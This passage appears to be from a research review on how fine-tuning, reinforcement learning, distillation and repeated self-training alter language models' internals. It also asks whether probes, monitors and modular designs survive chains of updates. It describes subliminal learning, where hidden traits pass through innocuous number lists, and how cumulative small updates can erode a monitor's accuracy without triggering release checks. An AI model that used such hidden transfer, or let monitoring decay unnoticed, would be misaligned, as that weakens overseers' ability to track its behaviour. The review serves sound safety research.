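The same paper, from October 2026, measures a real chain of updates to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model with a memory table of 320 million rows. The model looks up rows by the last two or three tokens and feeds them in at the second layer. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, starting with Northern Sami and Navajo and ending with Amharic, with 5,000 training examples for each.

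The experiment compares three ways of storing what the model learns. The first changes only the rows of the memory table that the training text looks up. The second keeps training a single shared LoRA adapter. The third trains a new LoRA adapter for each language and merges it into the weights before training the next one. After every task, each model processes the same maths and code problems. The table shows the relative drift, in per cent, of each model's activations just before the output layer from those of the original model.

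| After task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, memory table | 25 | 22 | 25 | 21 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Maths, shared LoRA | 46 | 49 | 75 | 69 | 67 | 85 | 97 |
| Maths, merged LoRA | 45 | 49 | 52 | 67 | 76 | 60 | 64 |
| Code, memory table | 13 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Code, shared LoRA | 25 | 26 | 30 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 39 |
| Code, merged LoRA | 25 | 27 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 34 | 35 |

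Drift levels off almost immediately with the memory table. On code, it keeps growing with either kind of LoRA. On maths, drift with shared LoRA is highest at the end, while drift with merged LoRA peaks after the fifth task and then falls.

The paper measures how much the steps cancel by dividing the squared total drift by the sum of the squared steps. The ratio is 1 if the cross terms between pairs of steps sum to zero, and lower if the steps tend to undo each other.

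| | Ratio, maths | Ratio, code | Maths drift if pairs contributed nothing | Measured maths drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 0.145 | 0.190 | 69% | 26% |
| Shared LoRA | 0.559 | 0.392 | 130% | 97% |
| Merged LoRA | 0.405 | 0.405 | 101% | 64% |

All three methods therefore drifted less than perpendicular steps of the same sizes would have. Where the curve is flat, the model kept changing but stayed about the same distance from its starting point. By the paper's calculations, each of the last six table updates moved the maths activations by about 26% on average, as much as the first update did. So a probe fitted after the third task could become inaccurate after the fourth, even though the model's distance from the original would barely change.

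The table has little effect on general text because all seven tasks together changed only 0.21% of its rows, and a text that looks up none of those rows produces exactly the same activations as before. The paper concludes that the table's effect on the base model is bounded, but seven rounds are weak evidence for that, particularly with one random seed, one task order, and tasks all of the same kind. A more varied series of tasks would change more rows, so ordinary text would look up changed rows more often.

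### Forgetting follows drift on a task's own inputs

The method that disturbed general text least was not the best at retaining its tasks. The next table covers the six languages that were followed by further training, except for the last row, which covers all seven.

| | Memory table | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on general text (maths and code averaged) | 21% | 68% | 50% |
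| Drift on a task's own inputs since learning it | 39% | 38% | 30% |
| Rise in loss since learning the task | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |
| Fall in accuracy, in points | 7.3 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Final accuracy | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

Across the 18 combinations of task and method, drift on the task's own inputs had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss. In a separate chain on Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.71.

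None of the methods changes the output layer, which multiplies the final activations by a fixed matrix *U* to get a score for each possible next token. If an input's final activations drift by *e*, its scores change by *Ue*, so a task's loss can change only through drift on that task's inputs. Drift on maths problems would predict forgetting of Navajo only if the activations for both kinds of text drifted together, and with the memory table they don't. Each new task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including rows for the chat format that every example used. At the ninth layer, activations had drifted by 31% on inputs from learned tasks and 4% on maths text.

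The memory table was also worse at learning. Right after training on Northern Sami, it gave the correct form for 13 of 64 test words, compared with 32 for shared LoRA and 31 for merged LoRA. In Navajo it got 6 right, compared with 23 for each of the others. Its accuracy fell only modestly partly because it had learned fewer forms that it could forget.

To track an old safety behaviour through a chain of updates, researchers need to measure drift on prompts that trigger it, because stable measurements on general text are weak evidence that the behaviour is unchanged.

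*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) is a more ambitious study of sequential fine-tuning, but it is not safe to rely on. It reports results for twenty large models trained on coding, then maths, then medical questions. Ten are closed models available only through their developers' interfaces, and the paper does not explain how they were fine-tuned. It describes the learning rate as both constant and decaying, and some of its references look garbled. Its finding that the middle layers drift most may be true, but it needs other evidence to support it.

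### Internals can keep drifting after behaviour settles

Steps also add up within a single training run, which has many more of them. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these rules, three of every six in the main experiment.

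The deleted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from half to almost zero, but the models could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a text. The activations for a deleted rule and its surviving equivalents stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps before they diverged.

The change in behaviour and the loss of the old representation have different causes, which the researchers separated by varying the learning rate *η*. Their optimiser makes every step roughly the same size, proportional to *η*. If all the steps point the same way, the weights move a distance proportional to *ηt* in *t* steps. If the steps are random, the distance grows only as *η*√*t*, like the perpendicular updates above. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a change caused by a steady push take 10 times as many steps, and one caused by noise 100 times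 as many. The change in behaviour matched the prediction for a steady push, and the loss of the old representation matched the prediction for noise. When the researchers removed the steady push after the behaviour had changed, the representation decayed just as before.

If this scaling holds more widely, it helps explain why gentle fine-tuning preserves structure. A developer who lowers the learning rate tenfold and trains for ten times as many steps gets the same change in behaviour with about a third of the random drift. Luo and colleagues also tested soft anchoring, which pulls the weights towards their original values. The loss of representations slowed or stopped, and the models still dropped the deleted rules as quickly as before.

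A small model trained on English and French text behaved similarly. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100. Until about step 100 it could relearn French immediately, but afterwards relearning was much harder. Code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the same gap between losing a behavior and losing the ability to relearn it quickly, but only in limited cases. None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a series of different tasks, but there is no reason to expect random drift to restart from zero with each new task. Many short updates could together carry a model past the point where old representations decay, even if each update stopped long before it.

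### Does reinforcement learning move a model less?

The training method affects how much each update changes a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning lost less performance on unrelated tests.

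The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the two models' outputs on the new task. This measures how far the successor's answer probabilities have moved from the parent's. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, the size of the change in weights explained 34% to 58%, and the change in activations 52% to 55%.

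The image task shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the parent network. The network must say whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. Suppose the parent gives an image a 60% chance of being a 4, 19% of being an 8, 1% of being a 2, and 20% of being odd. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards the even ones, so it tends towards 75% for 4, 24% for 8 and 1% for 2. Supervised training might instead label every even digit as a 2. Both successors would be right every time, but their divergence from the parent, measured in the direction used in the paper's proof, is 0.22 nats with reinforcement learning and 4.6 nats with supervised training.

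This suggests that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this by using supervised training with the labels closest to the parent's own probabilities. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting when supervised training uses answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows in a simple linear model that entirely correct examples can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style.

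KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in other studies. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence often went with less forgetting of instruction-following on one of two datasets, but each comparison had only six data points.

Small changes in output also don't guarantee small changes inside the model. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses for science questions, before and after training. The circuit found after supervised fine-tuning contained 52% of the original heads. The one found after reinforcement learning contained 68%, even though that model had moved further from the original in KL divergence. The original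 circuit included 297 of the model's roughly 576 heads, so choosing heads at random would have given overlaps of about 46% and 51%, and the supervised figure is barely better than chance. The reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so either it restored some of the original heads or the search is noisy.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, offer a cleaner comparison because both kinds of training started from the same base model and used the same maths data. Using crosscoders, they found that both trained models shared most features with the base model, but supervised training added many new features and dropped some old ones, while reinforcement learning changed few. Behaviour also changed more under supervised training, which cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a commonsense test from 78% to 30%, while reinforcement learning left it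 at 76%.

These crosscoders use the length penalty that Minder and colleagues found can make shared features look new, so the counts may be too high. The contrast between the two kinds of training is more credible, since both had the same penalty. Shi and colleagues also found that the 50 most distinctive features settled early in supervised training but kept changing during reinforcement learning. This might mean that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising a model for as long as it runs, but small errors can also easily reshuffle a top 50 when few features differ much from the base model.

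*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, in four models. After training on maths and on code, the average shift was 4.96 percentage points with supervised training and 1.53 with reinforcement learning. During supervised training, some behaviours drifted and then partly recovered, but the activations kept moving further from those of the original model. Penalising KL divergence from the original model more than halved the average shift in the two models trained this way, though it can suppress improvements.

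Reinforcement learning thus probably causes less drift per update than ordinary supervised training. We don't know whether this advantage lasts over many updates, because these studies cover only one round of adaptation, or two for Rojas Nunez and colleagues, and the seven-task chain used no reinforcement learning. None of the fine-tuning studies above measures a model's internals over more than seven successive updates, so any claim about the fiftieth successor is an extrapolation.

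### Why every update can pass while the chain fails

Many release tests compare a new model with the one it replaces. Suppose a monitor starts with an AUC of 0.95 and the developer investigates any drop of 0.05 or more, the threshold that Duan used. If each of ten updates lowers the AUC by 0.03, no update triggers an investigation, but the monitor ends at 0.65. Sampling error can also hide smaller losses. It is about 1.3 percentage points on a 1,000-question test with a score near 80%, so a loss of half a point per update is nearly undetectable until it has happened several times.

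Answers can also stay the same until they suddenly change. If the correct token leads its nearest rival by 2.0 in the output scores and each update reduces the lead by 0.3, the model still answers correctly after six updates, with a lead of 0.2, but gets the answer wrong after the seventh. An accuracy test would detect a change only at the seventh update, although all seven did the same amount of damage. Recording the lead as well as the answer would give earlier warning.

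Changes to the weights could accumulate in a similar way. In Wang's experiments, models that had moved by up to 0.045 could still exchange blocks with their parents, but one that had moved by 0.156 could not. Ten perpendicular updates of 0.045 would add up to 0.14, close to the failing value, and ten aligned ones would add up to 0.45. Wang did not test chains of updates, so these totals are only arithmetic.

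The obvious precaution is to compare each successor with both the first model and its immediate parent. Comparing only with the parent misses slow accumulation. The parent comparison is still needed to detect the kind of movement that the memory table produced, in which the model changes with each update without getting further from the first model.

### Drift without lost modules

A model can change a lot without losing its modules or becoming harder to interpret. In the seven-task chain, the memory-table method did not change the weights of any expert or router. But the combined output of the last layer's experts still changed by 74.5% on maths text, because the activations reaching them had changed. The router may also have chosen different experts.

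Large drift also doesn't have to make a model worse. Merged LoRA moved the maths activations by 64%, and the model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 55.5% to 73.4%. Shared LoRA moved them by 97%, and accuracy fell to 25.0%. Most of both accuracy changes seems to come from how often the model gave its final answer in a form the grader could read, which has little to do with mathematical ability. By CKA, however, the model that improved had changed its representation of the problems more, scoring 0.13 against 0.37 for shared LoRA (lower means more change).

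Under all three methods, over 96% of the squared drift on maths and code came from changes in the direction of the activations rather than their length. A refitted probe can often handle such changes. A loss of contrast between concepts is more worrying for readability. Elcock and colleagues found that supervised training brought the average activations for opposite behaviours, such as refusing and complying, closer together, which could make the two harder for any probe to tell apart. We can't tell from drift figures whether modules survive a chain of updates. That would take an ablation test after every update.

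## What structure does distillation pass on, once and over many generations?

A fine-tuned successor starts from its parent's weights, but a distilled student may start from random ones. If it does, any internal structure it shares with its teacher must have come through the teacher's outputs or arisen independently in both models.

### The distillation loss

A language model gives every possible next token a score *f*ᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation usually divides the scores by a temperature *T* first:

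*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*f*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% at *T* = 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% at *T* = 4. The higher temperature makes it easier to learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, which a plain label does not reveal. Training then minimises the KL divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the training inputs:

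loss = average of Σ *p*ᵢ(teacher) · ln[*p*ᵢ(teacher) / *p*ᵢ(student)]

Developers often add the ordinary loss on the true answers.

This formula doesn't include weights or activations. A student that counts duplicates could match the outputs of a teacher that sorts its list, and its loss would be zero. Matching outputs therefore doesn't determine which mechanism the student uses, even if the student is large enough to copy the teacher's method.

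### GPT-2 and its distilled copy

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the mechanisms of a teacher, GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters), and its student, DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters). Both models had to continue number sequences in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers measured how far each model's score for the correct next number exceeded its score for the last number in the prompt.

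To find each model's circuit, they went through the layers and replaced one component's activations at a time with averages from corrupted prompts. They kept every attention head and MLP whose removal cut the score difference by at least 20%. The circuit alone preserved about 80% of the difference in both models. Removing the circuit reduced the difference from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT2. They then paired heads by what they attended to, and tested the pairings with patching and probes. The table shows how much of the score difference disappeared when they ablated one head.

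| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to earlier mentions of similar tokens | 28% | no such head |
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carrying the numbers to the end of the prompt | 42% | 73% |
| Producing the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student kept three of the four roles but depends much more on each head than GPT-2, which probably has backup heads that partly take over when one fails. The student also seems to have merged two of GPT-2's MLPs. Its fifth MLP resembles both the tenth and the eleventh in GPT-2, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and all three help compute the next number. Another of GPT-2's MLPs has no clear counterpart in the student. It pushes the model towards repeating the last number, and GPT-2 does slightly better without it.

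The next-number head is easier to interpret in DistilGPT2 than in its teacher, GPT-2, because it rarely promotes the previous number along with the correct one. Haskins and Adams checked which tokens the head promotes most in each model. The correct number was among the top five in 87% of cases in GPT-2 and 97% in DistilGPT2. The previous number was also in the top five in 59% of cases in GPT-2, but in only 4% in DistilGPT2.

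A student can also have attention heads that resemble its teacher's without the ability they supported in the teacher. On the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 favours the correct name by 3.26, while DistilGPT2 slightly favours the wrong one. Yet DistilGPT2's head that attends to the previous token is almost identical to GPT-2's, and its heads that find and copy the name have the right pattern but attend more weakly. Someone who found these heads in DistilGPT2 could easily conclude that it can do the task.

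### Is the student more fragile because of distillation?

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study on BERT and DistilBERT, which read text in both directions, and on Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-billion-parameter student Minitron. DistilBERT also lacks the head for similar tokens. The next table gives the average loss on the number task, in percentage points, from ablating one component.

| Pair | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
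|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3 | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama and Minitron | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

All three students have half as many layers as their teachers. Spreading the same work over half as many components would roughly double the average loss, and the measured ratios are higher than that. But the experiment did not compare the students with ordinary models of the same size, so their fragility could come from being small instead of from being distilled. It also tested only damage to components inside the models, not whether the students fail more often on unusual inputs, although earlier work suggests that distilled models do.

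The pairing of components also needs some caution, because similar components can differ in importance. One MLP in BERT and its match in DistilBERT have a similarity of 0.93, but ablating the MLP reduces BERT's score difference by 77%, while ablating its match reduces DistilBERT's by only 5%. Haskins and Adams combine similarity and importance in one alignment score, which ranges from 0.89 to 0.98 for the three pairs on this task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still score 0.77, so a high score is weak evidence that the student inherited anything.

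Some students may also have inherited structure through copied weights rather than through the teacher's outputs. Minitron's developers deleted 16 of Llama's 32 layers, then trained the remaining model to match the original's outputs on 94 billion tokens. Minitron therefore started with heads copied from its teacher, which probably helps explain why this pair is the most similar. For DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT, the study describes the training data and the loss but not the starting weights. Training the same student once from copied layers and once from random weights would show how much structure the outputs alone pass on.

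### Training the mechanism to match

If the ordinary loss leaves the mechanism open, a developer can add a term for it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, paired attention heads in the teacher's circuit with heads in the student and minimised

loss = task loss + *λ* Σ [1 − CKA(student head, teacher head)]

The sum runs over the pairs of heads, and *λ* weights the matching term. CKA is suitable here because it can compare heads of different widths.

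Student heads were paired with teacher heads by ablating each head and measuring the accuracy that remained. A student head whose removal leaves the student at 67% is paired with the teacher head whose removal leaves the teacher closest to 67%. The rule is crude because two heads can matter equally to accuracy for different reasons.

The teacher was Llama 3 8B, and the students were the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. One task was tracking the contents of boxes, as in the work of Prakash and colleagues. The other used stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model must say where the owner believes it is. Circuit distillation trained only the student's circuit heads, 11 to 15% of all its attention heads. These are the accuracies of the 3-billion-parameter student:

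| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| The same, plus matching of whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| The same, plus matching of randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus matching of paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| *Teacher* | *85%* | *76%* |

Matching the paired heads closed more than half of the remaining gap on boxes but added little on beliefs. Pairing heads at random did real harm, so the pairing rule, though crude, must capture something useful.

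Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student on new box prompts, because higher accuracy doesn't prove that the teacher's mechanism transferred. CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71 during training, as expected, since the training optimised it. Two measures that were not part of the loss are more convincing. In the pairs whose teacher heads fetch the object most strongly, the share of the student heads' attention on the correct object rose from 37% to 56%. The rank correlation between the causal importance of student heads and that of their teacher counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.55.

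When the researchers trained the same heads on the teacher's answers alone, these two figures reached only 44% and 0.27, but accuracy on boxes still rose. A student can therefore learn much of the teacher's behaviour while its internal workings change little. The remedy requires access to the teacher's activations, a circuit that has already been mapped, and a student with some initial ability at the task, so its use is limited.

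### A shared starting point changes what outputs can carry

A teacher model's outputs can pass on traits that don't visibly appear in them when teacher and student start from the same weights. In a 2025 experiment on this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers prompted a model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy often named the cat as its favourite animal.

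The explanation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises, rests on the shared start. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change *δ*. Its outputs on any input then change by about *Jδ*, where *J* holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and minimises squared error, its first training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jδ*. The inner product of that step with *δ* is

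*δ* · *J*ᵀ*Jδ* = ‖*Jδ*‖²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, therefore never moves the student directly away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it towards them. With a different start, the two models have different matrices *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, but the more recent *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. A shared start seems to help transfer without being strictly necessary. The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the rate at which a Qwen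 model named the wolf from 9% to 50% with one size of LoRA adapter, but the effect weakened with larger adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

### Distilling a model into itself, again and again

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher, and each student can become the next teacher. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this process in kernel regression, which fits a function to data while penalising complicated functions. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression under some conditions.

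A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Computing it for every pair of *K* training inputs gives a *K*-by-*K* matrix, whose eigenvectors are patterns across the training set. Each pattern has an eigenvalue *d*. Any set of labels is a sum of these patterns, and fitting the labels multiplies each pattern's share by

*d* / (*c* + *d*)

where *c* is the strength of the penalty. Patterns with large eigenvalues, typically the broad and smooth ones, come through almost intact. Patterns with small eigenvalues shrink. The next round treats the predictions as its labels, so it multiplies by such a factor again.

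Take two patterns with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and set *c* = 0.1. Each round multiplies the first pattern by 1/1.1 = 0.91 and the second by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. After five rounds, the first keeps 0.91⁵, or about 62% of its original size, and the second keeps 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The first pattern is less than twice the size of the second after one round, but about 20 times its size after five.

This example holds *c* fixed, but in the theorem *c* changes from round to round. In the theorem, training stops at a fixed average error on the current labels, and *c* is whatever value produces that error. As the labels shrink, the same error allows a larger distortion relative to their size, so *c* grows. The right-hand columns repeat the example under this rule. The labels start with equal amounts of both patterns, and the error limit gives *c* = 0.1 in the first round.

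| Round | Fixed *c*: strong pattern | Fixed *c*: weak pattern | Fixed error: strong pattern | Fixed error: weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 61% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 13% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 68% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 62% | 3% | 0 | 0 |

The penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.48 and then to 4.4. By the fourth round the labels are so small that predicting zero everywhere satisfies the error limit. Mobahi and colleagues proved that this collapse is inevitable and that a stricter error limit delays it.

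The shrinkage can help before the collapse. In a fit to a noisy sine wave, early rounds of distillation removed noise and later rounds flattened the wave. Image classifiers' accuracy on new images similarly rose and then fell over about ten rounds.

Other experiments have found less decline. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, also trained each student on its teacher's predictions alone, and accuracy generally rose over ten generations. A single generation with a well-chosen temperature did better than all ten. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, started from stronger classifiers and mixed in the true labels. The first round improved accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, but the second lowered it in 9. None of these changes exceeded 0.3 percentage points.

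True labels also change the theory. If half of each round's target comes from them and half from the teacher, the two patterns in the fixed-*c* example settle at 83% and 33% instead of shrinking to zero. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, proved for linear regression that extra rounds never hurt if one chooses the best mixture at every step. On real data, repeated self-distillation cut the error by up to 47%. A developer can control how much each pattern shrinks by adjusting the mixture, but not by repetition alone.

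The theorem concerns how many patterns the fitted function uses. A function made of fewer patterns can still be spread over every neuron, so none of this shows that the network becomes easier to interpret.

### How rare content disappears

Generative models can also lose rare patterns by chance, because the text or images that one model produces for the next to train on may not include them. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in a thousand, each generation trains on 1,000 texts from the generation before, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. The phrase has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, and once it vanishes it can't return, because no later model trains on it. The chance that it has vanished rises to 73% by the fifth generation and 84% by the tenth.

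Researchers call the general process model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), when a training loop includes no real data, performance on rare subjects declines early and the model ends up producing a single outcome. Sampling at a low temperature speeds up this decline by cutting unlikely outputs from the training data. A loop that mixes in real data can remain stable if the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task.

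Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which severe collapse depends on strong assumptions, notably that new synthetic data replaces all earlier data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the old real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. Even then, some rare items may be lost.

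In image generators, the loss need not make a model simpler in a useful way. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that diffusion models trained in such a loop shift from generalising to memorising. Their output becomes less varied because they increasingly reproduce training images instead of learning a simpler underlying rule.

### A theory of refusal across generations

*Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) models a longer chain of distillations mathematically. In the model, an AI system receives harmless and hazardous requests and either answers or refuses each one. Two numbers describe the system, its general tendency to answer (*B*) and its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart (*K*). A third number, *γ*, sets how strongly distillation pulls the student towards the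 teacher's choices.

In one version, each generation teaches a new student, and all the students start out identical. The first teacher's influence then fades along the chain. If the new students have no initial preference and *γ* = 0.9, the difference between the rates of answering and refusing shrinks to 72% of its previous value with each generation, so about 4% remains after ten. If the students do have an initial preference, the chain settles at a point that depends on that preference and on *γ*, regardless of the first teacher.

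In the other version, students get progressively smaller. Each starts with its teacher's two numbers, reduced by a fraction *α*, before distillation partly restores them. There is a critical loss rate,

*α*(critical) = tanh *γ* / (1 + tanh *γ*)

which is 0.42 for *γ* = 0.9. Above it, both numbers fade to zero, and the model ends up answering half of all requests at random. Below it, some behaviour survives indefinitely, but which behaviour depends on the first model. If *K* is positive and larger than the size of *B*, the chain keeps telling harmless requests from hazardous ones. If *B* is positive and larger than the size of *K*, the chain loses that distinction and answers nearly everything.

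The critical rate is always below one half, so in this model even perfect imitation can't preserve the behaviour along a chain in which each student starts with less than half of its teacher's parameters. Yi and colleagues found that their formula for a single model fitted published refusal data well, but they have not tested their predictions about successive generations. The theory also covers only behaviour, and a chain could keep refusing at the same rate while its mechanism for refusing changed completely.

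### Why languages become more regular when learners pass them on

Repeated copying mostly loses things in the examples so far, but it can also create structure. The best-known case of this comes from research on language evolution. In iterated learning, one learner picks up a language from examples, then produces the examples for the next learner, and so on. Each learner sees only part of the language, a restriction known as the transmission bottleneck. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes the linguist Simon Kirby's 2001 simulations, which started from random languages. Over the generations the languages became compositional, meaning that parts of a word came to stand for parts of its meaning.

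When each learner hears only part of a language, this bottleneck removes whatever learners can't reconstruct from other examples, so reusable parts outlast exceptions. Suppose a language names 25 objects, five colours in each of five shapes, and each learner hears each object's name with a probability of one half. An arbitrary name, unrelated to the others, has a 3% chance of surviving five generations. A syllable meaning "red" occurs in five names, and a learner misses all five only 3% of the time, so the syllable has an 85% chance of surviving five generations.

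People produce the same effect only under certain conditions. In 2008, Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published experiments in which volunteers learned invented names for moving coloured shapes and passed their answers on to the next volunteer. In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn mainly because many pictures came to share one name. In the second, the experimenters removed duplicate names from what each learner saw, and the names then developed recurring parts for colour, shape and movement.

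The results with neural networks are more mixed. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), a review, describes an early simulation in which very small networks developed compositional languages with a bottleneck. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), two networks learned to communicate about objects. Periodically replacing them with new networks, which learned from a limited number of the old ones' examples, produced more structured languages. However, the degree to which similar objects had similar messages always rose at first, even without these replacements, so an early gain in structure isn't evidence that the bottleneck caused it.

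*The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) found that compositional languages emerged across generations for two ways of presenting the input objects but not for the others. Pairs of networks trained without generations never developed them. The researchers ran each condition only once.

### When does simplification produce readable structure?

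The languages became regular, rather than only losing detail as the copies did, under two conditions. The learner had to produce words for objects whose names it had never heard, which favors reusable parts. Something also had to keep every object from ending up with the same name. Without that second pressure, the human languages simplified by becoming ambiguous.

Repeated self-distillation on the same inputs has neither a bottleneck nor a pressure to keep different inputs distinct. Each student receives the teacher's predictions for the whole training set, and if the teacher gives two inputs the same answer, the loss does not separately penalize the student for doing the same. Weak patterns shrink, but the training does not favor rebuilding them from reusable parts. Model collapse does involve a bottleneck, because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output,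 but dropping a rare case barely affects a model's performance on the usual measures. Fresh real data counteracts this by keeping the distinctions in the training signal.

In ordinary distillation of language models, the student gets plenty of data but has less capacity than the teacher. Minitron trained on the teacher's full output probabilities for billions of tokens, but had only half the teacher's layers. Limited capacity can remove duplicate components, which would explain the merged MLPs and the cleaner next-number head in DistilGPT2. This could make some circuits easier to map, but it could also remove whatever the teacher used only occasionally.

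The larger obstacle is that iterated learning makes the messages regular, but messages are outputs, and none of the experiments with networks tested whether the networks' internals became more modular or easier to read. Regular outputs may not indicate orderly internals, since the trained copy in Kumar and colleagues' skull-drawing experiment reproduced the picture without the orderly parts behind it.

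A cleaner circuit in a late student could therefore mean that redundant parts merged, or that the student lost the exceptions those parts handled. Ablation on common inputs can't distinguish the two. An auditor would also need to test the late student on rare inputs that the first teacher handled correctly, including unusual dangerous requests that the teacher refused.

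## Do modules and readable structure built in by design survive later training?

A distilled student model has whatever internal organisation its training produced. Developers who want more control can build structure in, for instance by dividing a model into experts, removing most of its connections, or making it compute its answers from a list of named concepts. These designs usually guarantee only narrow properties, such as which connections exist or which weights an update can modify. The model still learns what its parts do, and later training can change that.

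### Which experts work together

A mixture-of-experts model is built with separate experts. Fine-tuning can't merge them, but it can change which tokens each expert receives and how that expert processes them. Lee and colleagues studied the first change in Moonlight-16B-A3B, an open model whose router picks 6 of 64 experts for each token in each layer.

The researchers grouped experts that often process the same tokens. To check that the groups weren't due to chance, they simulated 100 graphs for each layer, keeping each expert's popularity but randomizing which experts it was paired with. The real graphs were more modular than the simulated ones every time.

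They then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 maths examples and, separately, on 20,000 coding examples. Plain fine-tuning left the router free to change. A second version added load balancing, a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which developers use in pretraining so that no expert sits idle. A third used soft anchoring, which pulls the router towards its old choices but still lets it learn. In their main method, Router Prior Bias, each expert's score *z* for a token becomes

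*z*′ = *z* + *β* (log *π* − average of log *π*)

Here *π* is the average probability that the original router gave the expert on that question or answer, and *β* sets the strength of the pull. If the original router gave one expert 4% and another 1%, then with *β* = 1 the first expert's bias is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The researchers remove the bias after training, so the results describe what the router itself learned. A simpler anchor penalises the squared distance between the router's weights and their original values.

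These are the results after training on maths. The grouping column gives the NMI between the old and new groups, and the next column gives the share of each token's experts that stayed the same.

| Training | Grouping kept | Experts kept | Maths score | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
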